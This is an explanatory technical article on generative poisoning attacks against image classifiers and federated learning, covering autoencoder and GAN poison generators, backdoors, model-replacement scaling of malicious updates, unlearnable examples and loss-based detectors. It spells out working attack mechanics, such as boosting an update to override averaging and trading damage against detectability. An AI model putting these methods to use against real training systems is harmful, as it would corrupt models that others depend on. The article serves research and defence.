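# Generative Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks and Federated Learning

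## How training can be poisoned, and why attackers use generative models

A poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning model by tampering with what it learns from. The attacker acts during training, and the damage appears when the finished model misclassifies an email, a road sign or a medical scan. In a generative poisoning attack, a second neural network produces the harmful material, which may be fake training images, hidden triggers, or the numerical updates that participants in a shared training scheme send to a central server. Researchers have published such attacks since 2017, at first against single image classifiers and later against federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without pooling their data.

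*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. The taxonomy lists few real incidents. In one, attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter. In another, someone uploaded many near-identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which then misclassified the family. Both systems kept learning from new input after release. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Federated learning gives every participant a little of that control by design.

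### Supervised training and the federated round

A supervised model learns from labelled samples, such as pictures of handwritten digits marked with the correct digit. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called the weights, written $w$. A loss function measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps in the direction that reduces it. Engineers usually hold back some labelled samples, called the validation set, to check the model on data it was not trained on. Each training sample shifts the weights slightly, and a sample with a wrong label shifts them in the wrong direction. Deliberately giving samples wrong labels is called label flipping. It is the simplest poisoning attack and the usual baseline for more sophisticated attacks.

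In ordinary training, all samples sit in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed leaving them on the phones and tablets where people create them. A server holds the shared, or global, model. At the start of each round, it picks a random fraction of the devices (the clients) and sends them the current weights. Each selected client trains the model for a while on its own data, such as photographs and typed messages, which never leaves the device. The client then uploads the trained weights, and the server averages the weights from all selected clients to produce the next global model.

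The averaging formula, FedAvg, weights each client by how much data it holds. If $S_t$ is the set of clients selected in round $t$, client $k$ has $n_k$ samples, and $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model that client $k$ sends back, then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^{k}.$$

When all clients hold the same amount of data, this is a plain average. Equivalently, each client can send only an update, the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ between its trained model and the one it received. The server then averages the updates and adds the result to the old weights. FedAvg is one of several aggregation rules, and many of the alternatives were designed to resist attacks.

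Client datasets usually differ in distribution because each reflects one person's habits. McMahan and colleagues treat such non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) data as a defining feature of the federated setting. Since honest clients' updates already point in many directions, an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack. McMahan and colleagues mention clients that send corrupted updates, but leave the problem outside their paper's scope.

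### What attackers aim at, and what they know

In data poisoning, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or alters samples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters. A malicious client in federated learning can do either, by following the normal training procedure on poisoned data or by sending the server arbitrary model updates.

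Attacks also differ in the damage they are meant to cause. An untargeted attack, which the NIST taxonomy calls an availability attack, lowers a model's overall accuracy, so the digit reader gets worse at every digit. A targeted attack is meant to cause one chosen error, such as reading a 1 as a 7, without changing the model's other predictions. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger. For example, a digit reader with a backdoor might read any digit with a small white square in the corner as a 7, but still read digits without the square correctly.

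Two measures describe most results: main-task accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs, and attack success rate, which is the fraction of chosen inputs that receive the output the attacker wants. An untargeted attack lowers main-task accuracy, so anyone who monitors accuracy will probably notice. According to Vassilev and colleagues, untargeted attacks on federated models also usually require control of a large share of the clients. A good backdoor barely changes main-task accuracy, so a server that checks only accuracy can accept a backdoored model.

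In many systems, the attacker doesn't assign the labels. For example, an antivirus engine decides whether an uploaded file counts as malware. An attacker who can't choose the labels needs a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned sample has a label that looks correct to a person and the harm comes from the sample's content.

The less an attacker knows about the victim model, the harder the attack. A white-box attacker knows the model's training data, architecture and settings. This is rarely realistic, but it gives a worst case to test against. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attackers fall between the two. A common method for them is to train a surrogate model as a stand-in for the victim, craft poison against it, and hope that the poison also works on the victim. A malicious federated client has an unusual kind of partial knowledge, because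 the server sends it the complete current weights in every round for which it is selected, but it never sees other clients' data.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Label flipping needs no mathematics, but it can require a large percentage of bad samples to do much harm. An attacker with a small budget wants each sample to count, and so has to ask which samples would hurt most. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the question as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

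$$D_p^{*} \in \arg\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, w).$$

In the inner problem, on the right, the victim finds weights $\hat{w}$ that minimise the training loss on the clean data $D_{\text{tr}}$ plus the poison $D_p$. In the outer problem, the attacker picks the poison so that the resulting weights give the highest possible loss on clean validation data $D_{\text{val}}$. The poison affects the outer loss only through these weights. For a targeted attack, the attacker relabels the validation set with the wrong labels it wants the model to predict, and minimises the loss on those labels instead.

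As a toy example, suppose the model is a single number, the average of its training values, and nine clean values average 10. The attacker may add one value $p$ between 0 and 30. The victim's average becomes $(90 + p)/10$, so its squared distance from the correct 10 is $((p - 10)/10)^2$. The attacker maximizes this distance by choosing $p = 30$, which moves the model to 12. The attacker can solve this on paper because the inner problem, training the model, has an exact formula for its result given any $p$. The best poison is at the edge of the allowed range, where an outlier check would be most likely to flag it.

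Early attacks on simple classifiers such as support vector machines worked roughly by replacing the inner problem with the equations that hold at its solution and deriving a gradient from those equations. This approach does not work for neural networks. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that nested problems of this type are NP-hard even when the outer function is linear and the inner one quadratic, which means that no efficient general method is known. Only gradient methods are practical with millions of weights, and the exact gradient requires a product with the inverse of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. For a network with one million weights, that table has a trillion entries. Some methods avoid writing it out, but many of them still take a lot of time or memory.

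Muñoz-González and colleagues partly solved this problem. Their method trains the victim for a limited number of steps, then runs the training backwards, accumulating the gradient and recovering each earlier set of weights instead of storing them all. They present it as the first poisoning attack able to target neural networks without a surrogate. Accounts differ on which networks they tested. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports only a single-layer network, while Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list a convolutional network, the standard type for images. Work in 2020 extended differentiation through several training steps to realistic architectures.

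Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, met the same obstacle from another side. They let the victim take one training step on a poisoned image and asked how the loss on normal images would change if the poisoned image changed slightly. The chain rule turns this into a second derivative, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the pixels:

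$$\frac{\partial w^{(p)}}{\partial x_p} = -\alpha\, \frac{\partial^2 L_p}{\partial w\, \partial x_p},$$

where $x_p$ is the poisoned image, $L_p$ the model's loss on it, $\alpha$ the step size and $w^{(p)}$ the weights after the step. Yang and colleagues judged this term too awkward to compute directly. Their first method therefore estimates the effect by brute force: change one pixel a little, inject the image again, measure the loss again, and go on to the next pixel.

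An image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so improving one poisoned digit once takes 784 such trials. Improving a hundred digits fifty times each would take 3.92 million. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, another standard test set, has 3,072 values, so each improvement takes about four times as many trials, and each trial needs more computation because the network is larger. The search produces a fixed set of images, and the attacker has to start it again to make another.

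### What a generator adds

With a generator, the attacker adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a network $G_\theta$ that outputs samples, rather than the pixels of each sample. The outer problem becomes a search for the $\theta$ whose output does the most damage. After that search, each new sample takes one pass through the network. Yang and colleagues report that their second method, built on an autoencoder, produced poison up to 239 times faster than their pixel-by-pixel method and reduced the victim's accuracy slightly less. In general, training a generator takes computation up front, and the poison can only be as harmful as the generator is able to make it, so the method is worthwhile when an attacker needs many samples or needs fresh ones often. Federated learning is such a case, since the global model changes every round and poison fitted to old weights may become less effective.

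Attackers use generative models for plausibility as well as speed. An unconstrained search tends to produce extreme samples, as in the toy case above, and a standard defence is to delete training samples that lie far from the rest. A generator that has learned what real data look like can keep its output close to them. Zhao and colleagues, who count generative attacks as one of six families of data-poisoning algorithm, write that GANs can make samples indistinguishable from legitimate ones, which is a strong claim for a survey to make about a whole family. A sample can also look natural to a person and still produce a model update that looks unusual to the server, as a natural picture of a 1 with the label 7 will.

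Generators also supply data that the attacker lacks. An attacker who controls a federated client and wants 1s read as 7s may have no 1s, because each client holds only part of the data, and cannot ask the other clients for theirs. But the client receives the global model, which has learned from the other clients' data, and the attacker can use it to guide a generator toward producing 1s. PoisonGAN does this by using the global model as the discriminator, according to *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026). Of the three attractions, this one is the most specific to federated learning, because it removes the need for suitable data, which simpler attacks assume the attacker has.

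### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

An autoencoder consists of two networks in a row. The encoder compresses a sample into a shorter code, and the decoder reconstructs the sample from that code. Training minimises the difference between input and output. Because the code is too short to hold every pixel separately, the network has to capture regularities such as strokes and edges. Yang and colleagues' autoencoder for MNIST has 784 inputs, two layers of 200 units and 784 outputs. To generate poison, an attacker keeps the architecture but trains the network to alter real samples in ways that raise the victim's loss.

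A generative adversarial network, or GAN, starts from random noise. Its generator $G$ turns a noise vector $z$ into a sample. A second network, the discriminator $D$, looks at samples and outputs the probability that each is real. The two train against each other on a single objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

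The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a low one. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the sum and the generator's weights to lower it. The generator can lower the sum only by producing samples that pass as real. In the ideal end state, generated samples have the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than assign every sample a probability of one half. In practice, training can fall short of this. The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of samples that pass as real, such as 7s in a single style. A poisoner using such a generator gets many nearly identical samples, which are easier to detect.

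When an ordinary GAN is trained on all ten digits, the input noise determines which digit it produces. A conditional GAN gives both networks an extra input $y$, usually a class label. The objective keeps its form, with $D(x \mid y)$ in place of $D(x)$ and $G(z \mid y)$ in place of $G(z)$, and the discriminator must judge both whether a sample is real and whether it fits the label. The attacker can then choose which class to generate, which suits targeted attacks. Liu and colleagues give the generator's loss as $-\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z \mid y))]$, a common variant. It serves the same purpose as the second term above but gives the generator a stronger signal early in training, when the discriminator rejects nearly every generated sample.

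Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise, without a GAN's contest between two networks. During training, random noise is mixed into a real image a little at a time until only noise remains. Because the noise added at each step is known, a network can learn to predict it from the noisy image, using the squared error between predicted and actual noise as the loss. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step. A class label or a text description can steer the process. Training is steadier than a GAN's and mode collapse is less of a problem, but generation is slower, since one image may take dozens or hundreds of passes through the network where a GAN takes one. Many diffusion models already trained on enormous image collections are available to download, so an attacker may need little data of their own.

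### Dilution in the average, and how scaling offsets it

Good poison does not guarantee influence over a federated model, because averaging thins it out. Take a server with 100 clients, of which an attacker controls 5, a malicious-client share of 5%. Each round the server draws 20 clients at random. On average 20 × 5/100 = 1 of them is malicious. The actual number varies, and the chance of drawing none is

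$$\frac{\binom{95}{20}}{\binom{100}{20}} \approx 0.32.$$

About 32% of rounds contain no attacker, and honest clients spend those rounds undoing any earlier poisoning. About 42% contain exactly one attacker, and the remaining 26% contain two or more. If all clients hold the same amount of data, a lone attacker's model makes up 1/20 of the average.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the global model, and the attacker's poisoned training moves it to 0.90. If the 19 honest clients leave it unchanged on average, the new global value is 0.50 + 0.40/20 = 0.52, so the weight moves only a twentieth as far as the attacker wanted. But the server does not check how a client arrived at its numbers, so the attacker can multiply its update by 20 before uploading it, sending 0.50 + 20 × 0.40 = 8.50. The average is then 0.50 + 8.00/20 = 0.90, the value the attacker wanted.

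Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this model replacement. If $G^t$ is the current global model and $X$ the model that the attacker wants in its place, the attacker submits

$$\tilde{L} = \gamma\,(X - G^t) + G^t, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta},$$

where $n$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ a server setting that controls how far the global model moves each round. Under plain averaging $\eta$ equals $n$ divided by the number of clients drawn, so $\gamma$ is simply that number, 20 in the example. Their own image experiment drew 10 clients out of 100 and set $\eta = 1$, which moves the global model by only a tenth of the average update, and the factor came to 100.

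A single malicious client, selected in a single round, immediately brought the global model to almost 100% accuracy on the backdoor without reducing main-task accuracy. Poisoned data without scaling failed to plant the backdoor in one round. When the attack ran repeatedly on images, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, 8 malicious ones were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy. Data poisoning required many times more, though the paper is inconsistent about the number, giving 400 participants in its introduction and 2.5%, or roughly 2,000, in its results.

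The formula assumes that the honest updates cancel out, which is only approximately true. They cancel best when the global model has nearly finished learning. If the honest clients in the example lowered the weight by 0.05 on average, the result would be 0.8525 instead of 0.90. If two attackers in the same round each multiplied their update by 20, the weight would overshoot to 1.30, so the attackers in the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues split one update between them. The backdoor also faded over later rounds as honest training overwrote it, and it faded faster when the trigger resembled data that honest clients held.

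Other groups have found scaling less decisive. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), the honest updates did not cancel, and the attackers used an adjustable factor between 1 and the number of clients. Higher factors helped most when the clients' datasets were similar. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that factors of 5 and 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy. Scaling can also be detected by a server that can inspect individual updates, because multiplying an update by 20 makes it 20 times as long. Bagdasaryan and colleagues answered that many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, and that an attacker facing a length check can scale just up to the limit.

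## Autoencoders that produce harmful training samples

Yang and colleagues developed the first generative poisoning attack on neural networks to save time. Their existing method for finding harmful training images took almost an hour for one small colour photograph, so they replaced its slowest step with an autoencoder. Two years later, *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) used a similar network for a different purpose, to ruin a classifier by slightly changing every image in its training set while leaving the labels correct. These two papers come first in Zhao and colleagues' list of generative attacks. Both are now mostly of historical interest, although many later attacks build on the second.

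### The direct gradient method

The victim in the 2017 paper is a trained image classifier that keeps learning from new data. The attacker knows the classifier's architecture and exact weights, and can insert any image with any label. The attacker starts with an ordinary image that has a wrong label, such as a handwritten 5 labelled 6, and in each round changes the image to try to raise $L_i$, the victim's loss on a group of normal images after one training step on the poisoned image $x_p$.

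If that step leaves the victim with weights $w^{(p)}$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_p} = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w^{(p)}} \cdot \frac{\partial w^{(p)}}{\partial x_p}.$$

The first factor is an ordinary gradient, and the second contains the mixed second derivative that was an obstacle for Yang and colleagues. Their MNIST victim network has 784 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs, or about 50,900 weights, so the full table of second derivatives would have about 40 million entries.

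The attacker avoids this table by testing pixels one at a time. After testing every pixel, the attacker raises or lowers each one's value by a fixed amount, whichever increases the loss, and begins the next round. The search stops when the loss on normal images hardly changes between rounds.

The resulting images surprised the researchers. An image of a 5 labelled 6 drifted towards a distorted pattern that still looked like a 5. Random noise labelled 6 turned into a blurry 6, although they had expected the most harmful image for that label to look nothing like a 6. They tentatively suggest that an image with roughly the right structure but very different details disturbs learning the most. Ordinary images were also better starting points than noise because the loss rose faster.

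### The generative loop

The second method replaces the pixel trials with an autoencoder that the attacker has trained beforehand. Each round has four steps:

1. The autoencoder produces a new version of the poisoned image, and the attacker attaches the wrong label.
2. The victim takes one training step on it.
3. The attacker runs a group of normal images through the changed victim. It records the total loss and the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels of the normal images.
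4. The attacker subtracts the previous round's loss from the new one. This difference is the reward. The attacker uses it to weight the gradient, and updates the autoencoder with the result.

Suppose the loss on normal images was 2.0 after the previous round and is now 2.6. The reward is +0.6, which encourages the autoencoder to continue in the same direction. If the loss then falls to 2.3, the reward is −0.3, which discourages the last change. The gradient provides detail about individual pixels. Yang and colleagues explain the weighting only in general terms.

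They call the victim the "discriminator", by analogy with a GAN, but it is an ordinary classifier whose loss serves as the training signal. It does not classify images as real or generated.

Each round of this loop needs one training step of the victim, while the direct method needs one for every pixel. The direct method also evaluates the whole group of normal images after each pixel trial, so larger groups slow it down much more than they slow the loop. Yang and colleagues tried groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 images. The unpoisoned victims scored 96.82% on MNIST and 71.20% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy columns below give the victim's lowest accuracy under each method.

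| Dataset | Group size | Time per image, generative | Time per image, direct | Accuracy, generative | Accuracy, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 3.88 s | 345.85 s | 16.59% | 8.84% |
| MNIST | 100 | 3.41 s | 36.18 s | 17.03% | 9.64% |
| MNIST | 10 | 3.84 s | 4.18 s | 16.41% | 9.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 14.40 s | 3,447.8 s | 20.74% | 20.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 11.69 s | 580.70 s | 20.88% | 20.91% |
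| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 12.56 s | 259.60 s | 23.40% | 20.81% |

The generative method's published speed-up of 239 times over the direct method comes from CIFAR-10 with groups of 1,000, where the two did almost equal damage. On MNIST, the generative method was consistently weaker. With groups of 1,000, it reduced the victim model's accuracy to 16.59%, while the direct method reduced it to 8.84%, slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the small network and dataset, on which their generative method converged too fast.

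### How much of the speed-up survives

The 239-fold speed-up depends on using larger groups than the direct method needed. On CIFAR-10, the direct method did practically the same damage with groups of 10 as with groups of 1,000, and took 259.6 seconds instead of 3,447.8. The generative method's fastest run did equal damage in 11.69 seconds, a speed-up of about 22 times over the direct method with groups of 10. On MNIST with groups of 10, the generative method was a third of a second faster per image but did less damage.

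The baseline is also slower than it had to be. The attacker never needs all 40 million second derivatives, only their product with the first factor in the chain rule. Call that factor $v$ and treat it as a fixed list of numbers. Then

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_p} = -\alpha\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_p}\left( v \cdot \frac{\partial L_p}{\partial w} \right),$$

where $L_p$ is the loss on the poisoned image and $\alpha$ the size of the training step. The expression in brackets is a single number. Automatic differentiation, the technique that training software uses to compute gradients, can find its gradient for all the pixels at once, at a cost of a few ordinary passes through the network. A direct method built this way would need one victim update per round, as the generative method does, and most of the advantage would probably disappear. Yang and colleagues made no such comparison.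 Their result shows that an autoencoder beats trying pixels one at a time, which is a much weaker claim than that generators beat gradients.

Their generator also learns from a rough signal. The gradient in step 3 measures how the loss would change if the *normal* images changed, but the attacker can't change those. The attacker needs to know how the poisoned image affects the loss through the victim's training step. Yang and colleagues argue that chaining two first derivatives calculates the second derivative implicitly, but the gradient they feed back never passes through that training step. The reward does reflect the poison's effect, but only as one number for the whole image. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this can be enough. No experiment removes the reward or the gradient to test which one makes the poison effective.

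Part of the damage comes from the wrong label alone. On MNIST, with groups of 100, one unmodified mislabelled image cut accuracy from 96.82% to about 70%. The drop is unusually large because the victim takes a training step on the poisoned image by itself. In an ordinary batch of 64 images, it would contribute one sixty-fourth of the gradient. Yang and colleagues concede that regular retraining on a larger scale could weaken the attack. Their figures are a worst case because the victim trains on the poisoned image alone and the attacker knows the model's weights.

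The paper also gives no figures for the speed of a generator that is trained once and then reused. One pass through a small autoencoder takes milliseconds, so the measured 14.4 seconds must cover a search of many rounds for one image.

### A detector based on loss

Yang and colleagues proposed a defence against their own attack. The system records the model's loss on each incoming training sample and issues a warning if the loss exceeds a threshold. Once the number of warnings passes a second threshold, the system tests the model's accuracy on held-out validation data. If the accuracy looks abnormal, it raises an alarm; otherwise, it resets the warning count. Retraining usually computes the loss anyway, so the check adds very little computation.

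The detector works because the poisoned labels contradict what the model has learned. The usual cross-entropy loss on a sample is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the attached label. A clear 6 labelled 6 might get $p = 0.97$ and a loss of 0.03, while a 5 labelled 6 might get $p = 0.001$ and a loss of 6.9. On MNIST, every poisoned sample had a clearly larger loss than any normal one, even when the poisoned images were random noise.

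The paper tests this check only on MNIST, which is an easy case. On harder data, honest samples with unusual content or wrong labels would also trigger warnings, which is a reason to have the accuracy test as a second stage. Yang and colleagues also did not test the detector against an attacker who deliberately keeps the loss below the threshold. pGAN, a later design, lets the attacker adjust this trade-off between damage and detectability.

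### Learning to Confuse

Feng and colleagues kept the labels correct, so a loss check has no mislabelled samples to detect. They had in mind an organisation that agrees to release internal data for peer assessment or academic research but doesn't want the recipient to build a good model from it. In this scenario, the data's owner does the poisoning and controls every sample.

Their generator is an encoder-decoder network that takes an image and outputs noise to add to it. The last layer multiplies a function with values between −1 and 1 by a small constant $\epsilon$, so no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.032 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for ImageNet photographs and 0.3 for MNIST. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the MNIST limit allows changes of almost a third of the full range, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the noise as imperceivable.

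The attacker doesn't know which model the recipient will train, so it trains the generator against an imaginary victim, a classifier of its own. The task is the two-level problem again, with the generator's weights $\xi$ in place of individual poisoned images. For one training step, starting from classifier weights $\theta_i$, the calculation is

$$\theta' = \theta_i - \alpha_f \nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta_i}(x + g_\xi(x)),\, y), \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi + \alpha_g \nabla_\xi\, \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta'}(x),\, y).$$

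The first formula trains the classifier $f$ on an image $x$ with added noise $g_\xi(x)$, keeping the correct label $y$. The second changes the generator so that the updated classifier does worse on the clean image. The gradient for this second step passes through the classifier's training step, a calculation the 2017 paper avoided.

Feng and colleagues separated the training of the classifier and the generator because neither converged when the two were updated in turn. In each trial, a new classifier first trains on noisy images from a frozen generator, and the program stores the classifier's weights at every step. The program then goes through the stored weights in order. From each set, it computes a pseudo-update, the first formula above, with the current generator and uses the result to improve the generator. The stored weights stay fixed during this stage. The idea comes from reinforcement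 learning, where some methods train against a frozen copy of a network for stability. A second version saves memory by updating a copy of the generator while the original produces the noise, then replacing the original with the copy at the end of the trial. The experiments used 500 trials.

Classifiers trained on the altered images did badly on clean ones. Over ten repetitions, average accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25% on MNIST and from 77.28% to 28.77% on CIFAR-10. On a two-class ImageNet task, telling a bulbul (a songbird) from a jellyfish, it fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. That test set had only 100 images, and the result varied by about 11 points between runs. The MNIST figure is far below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the classifier must have learned something that made it consistently wrong. The effect needs fairly strong noise,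 as accuracy on MNIST dropped suddenly once $\epsilon$ passed 0.15.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Feng and colleagues showed them the noise alone. The classifiers still picked the correct label for 95.15% of the MNIST test set, 93.00% of the ImageNet one and 72.98% of the CIFAR-10 one. The generator had in effect added a faint code for the class to each image. The classifiers learned to read this code, which clean test images lack, because that was easier than learning what a 7 or a jellyfish looks like.

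The noise's effect doesn't depend much on which model is trained on it. On MNIST, it also worked against networks of twice and half the original width, and against two methods that are not neural networks, a random forest of 300 decision trees and a support vector machine. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it transferred to three standard families of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). This is an advance on the 2017 attack, which assumed the attacker knew the network's weights. But the attacker has to control the whole training set.

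A small change to the objective lets the attacker choose which errors the classifier makes. The generator lowers the classifier's loss on a wrong target label instead of raising its loss on the correct one. Feng and colleagues tried to make a classifier read each digit as the next one up, with 9 read as 0. The classifier gave the target label for 79.7% of test digits and the correct label for only 1.48%.

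### What newer generators can do, and where they fail

Since 2021, researchers have called such images unlearnable examples and presented them as protection for people whose photographs end up in training sets without their consent. In the 2021 version, the noise drives the training loss close to zero, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from the image. *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk et al., 2026) distinguishes unlearnable examples from poisoning by their defensive purpose. Technically, they are still a clean-label, untargeted attack, and *FUSE* (Cai, Xu et al., 2026) acknowledges that someone could use the perturbations to interfere with model training.

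Timings from this literature support the speed argument better than the 2017 figures do. The generator that Cai and colleagues built takes 21.24 seconds per training pass over CIFAR-10 and needs 50 passes, or about 18 minutes. Once trained, it takes 0.004 milliseconds per image, or a fifth of a second for the 50,000 training images. An older generator, GUE, took 321.10 seconds per pass and 0.194 milliseconds per image on the same hardware. Cai and colleagues compared only these two generators, so it is still unknown how long an equally good search without a generator would take.

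A single generator can also perturb images from many datasets. In *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, Li, Cai and colleagues trained one that perturbs any image in a single pass, including images whose classes, styles and resolutions were absent from its training data. They trained it on artificially varied images and tied each perturbation to a class label, so that the perturbation depends less on what the image shows.

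Using a generator doesn't guarantee this kind of saving. *MTL-UE* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) designs perturbations against models that learn several tasks at once. *MUGEN* (2026) describes this method as generator-based, but *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (Qu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) counts it among those that need a new optimisation for every dataset. Meerza and colleagues use a pretrained diffusion autoencoder, which encodes an image as 512 numbers and rebuilds it from that code by removing noise. They still search for the harmful change to each code step by step, and repeat the search as their surrogate model learns. The resulting images look more plausible because a change to the code appears as a slight shift in lighting or tone instead of visible grain.

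The protection has turned out to be much weaker against pretrained models. Until recently, most tests used victim models that start from random weights, but in practice many people start from a model pretrained on a large image collection. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested such models in *When Priors Backfire*. On CIFAR-10 images with GUE's perturbations, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 12.97% accuracy. The same network with ImageNet pretraining reached 71.42%, against 86.48% on clean data. With One-for-All, another generator-based method, pretraining raised accuracy from 24.85% to 72.81%. A pretrained network can already recognise shapes and textures, so the code in the noise is no longer the easiest thing to learn. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers one by one with random ones, the perturbations steadily regained their effect.

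Their remedy is a new generator, BAIT, which learns perturbations strong enough to override the image content, so that the network classifies a cat carrying the perturbation for "truck" as a truck. Like *Learning to Confuse*, it accounts for the classifier's next training step. BAIT limited the pretrained ResNet-50 to 14.82% accuracy. On a smaller pretrained network, it remained effective under moderate JPEG compression but failed at the strongest setting, where accuracy recovered to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for equally compressed clean images.

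Blurring the images before training also removes much of the noise. When Cai and colleagues applied a low-pass filter, which discards fine detail, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network trained on GUE's images rose from 13.25% to 41.97%. They trained their own generator with random bands of detail removed, and it kept accuracy at 10.13% after filtering. It was much less effective against CLIP, a large pretrained model that links images with text, whose accuracy fell from 90.52% to 86.24% when they fine-tuned only its last layers on the perturbed images. Qu and colleagues found that perturbations from several recent methods did not consistently lower performance across vision tasks.

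Li, Cai and several of their co-authors at Western University worked on both the pretraining and the filtering paper, and each paper exposes a weakness in older methods to introduce a new one that fixes it. The weaknesses are plausible because ordinary steps such as fine-tuning and compression produce them. The fixes still need testing by people who want to break them. All the accuracies quoted for these perturbations come from models trained entirely on perturbed images. A data owner can perturb its whole collection, but a malicious client in federated learning can't perturb all the training data, because the honest clients train on clean images.

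## A GAN that trades damage against detection

A simple loss threshold could catch the images that Yang and colleagues generated for MNIST. An attacker who expects a filter may prefer poison that does less harm per sample but stays in the training set. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) introduces pGAN, a GAN with a third network that stands in for the victim classifier. The attacker controls the tradeoff with a single weight $\alpha$, which sets how much of the generator's training signal comes from making samples pass as real and how much from damaging the classifier.

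### Three networks and one objective

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to read 3s as 5s, and can insert images labelled 5. The generator $G$ turns random noise into images that will carry this label. The discriminator $D$ compares them with real 5s. The classifier $C$ trains on a mixture of real 3s, real 5s and generated images. If $Y_p$ is the class whose label the attacker uses, the discriminator's objective is the one from a conditional GAN:

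$$V(D, G) = \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid Y_p)))] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_x(x \mid Y_p)}[\log D(x \mid Y_p)].$$

The classifier's objective is its ordinary training loss $L_C$ with a minus sign in front:

$$W(C, G) = -\big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}[L_C(G(z \mid Y_p))] + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_x}[L_C(x)]\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of poison in the classifier's training mixture. All three networks train on a weighted sum of the two:

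$$\min_G \max_{D,\, C}\; \alpha\, V(D, G) + (1 - \alpha)\, W(C, G).$$

The discriminator raises $V$ by getting better at spotting fakes, and the classifier raises $W$ by lowering its loss, as in normal training. The generator lowers the sum by producing images that the discriminator accepts as real and images that the classifier gets wrong. When $\alpha = 1$, only the discriminator matters and pGAN is an ordinary conditional GAN, while at $\alpha = 0$ nothing keeps the generated images close to real data.

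In the digit experiments, the discriminator and the classifier each took four training steps for every generator step. The paper's appendix omits the "1 −" inside the logarithm in the discriminator's update. This must be a mistake, because the update as written would reward the discriminator for accepting fakes.

pGAN's objective is much easier to optimise than the two-level problem, because the generator raises the classifier's loss on the poison itself and not on clean validation data. The gradient therefore runs straight from the classifier through the generated image to the generator, and the attacker needs no second derivatives. But a high loss on the poison doesn't guarantee errors on clean images, which are what the attacker wants.

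### How α changes the poison

Leave $\lambda$ aside for a moment. For a single image, the generator then minimises

$$\alpha \ln(1 - D) - (1 - \alpha) L,$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the image is real and $L$ is the classifier's loss on it. As a toy example, suppose the generator can make only two images, both labelled 5. Image A is a slightly odd 5, with $D = 0.6$ and $L = 0.5$. Image B looks much more like a 3, with $D = 0.1$ and $L = 3$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, A scores −0.87 and B scores −0.39, so the generator learns to make A. At $\alpha = 0.1$, A scores −0.54 and B scores −2.71, so it learns to make B.

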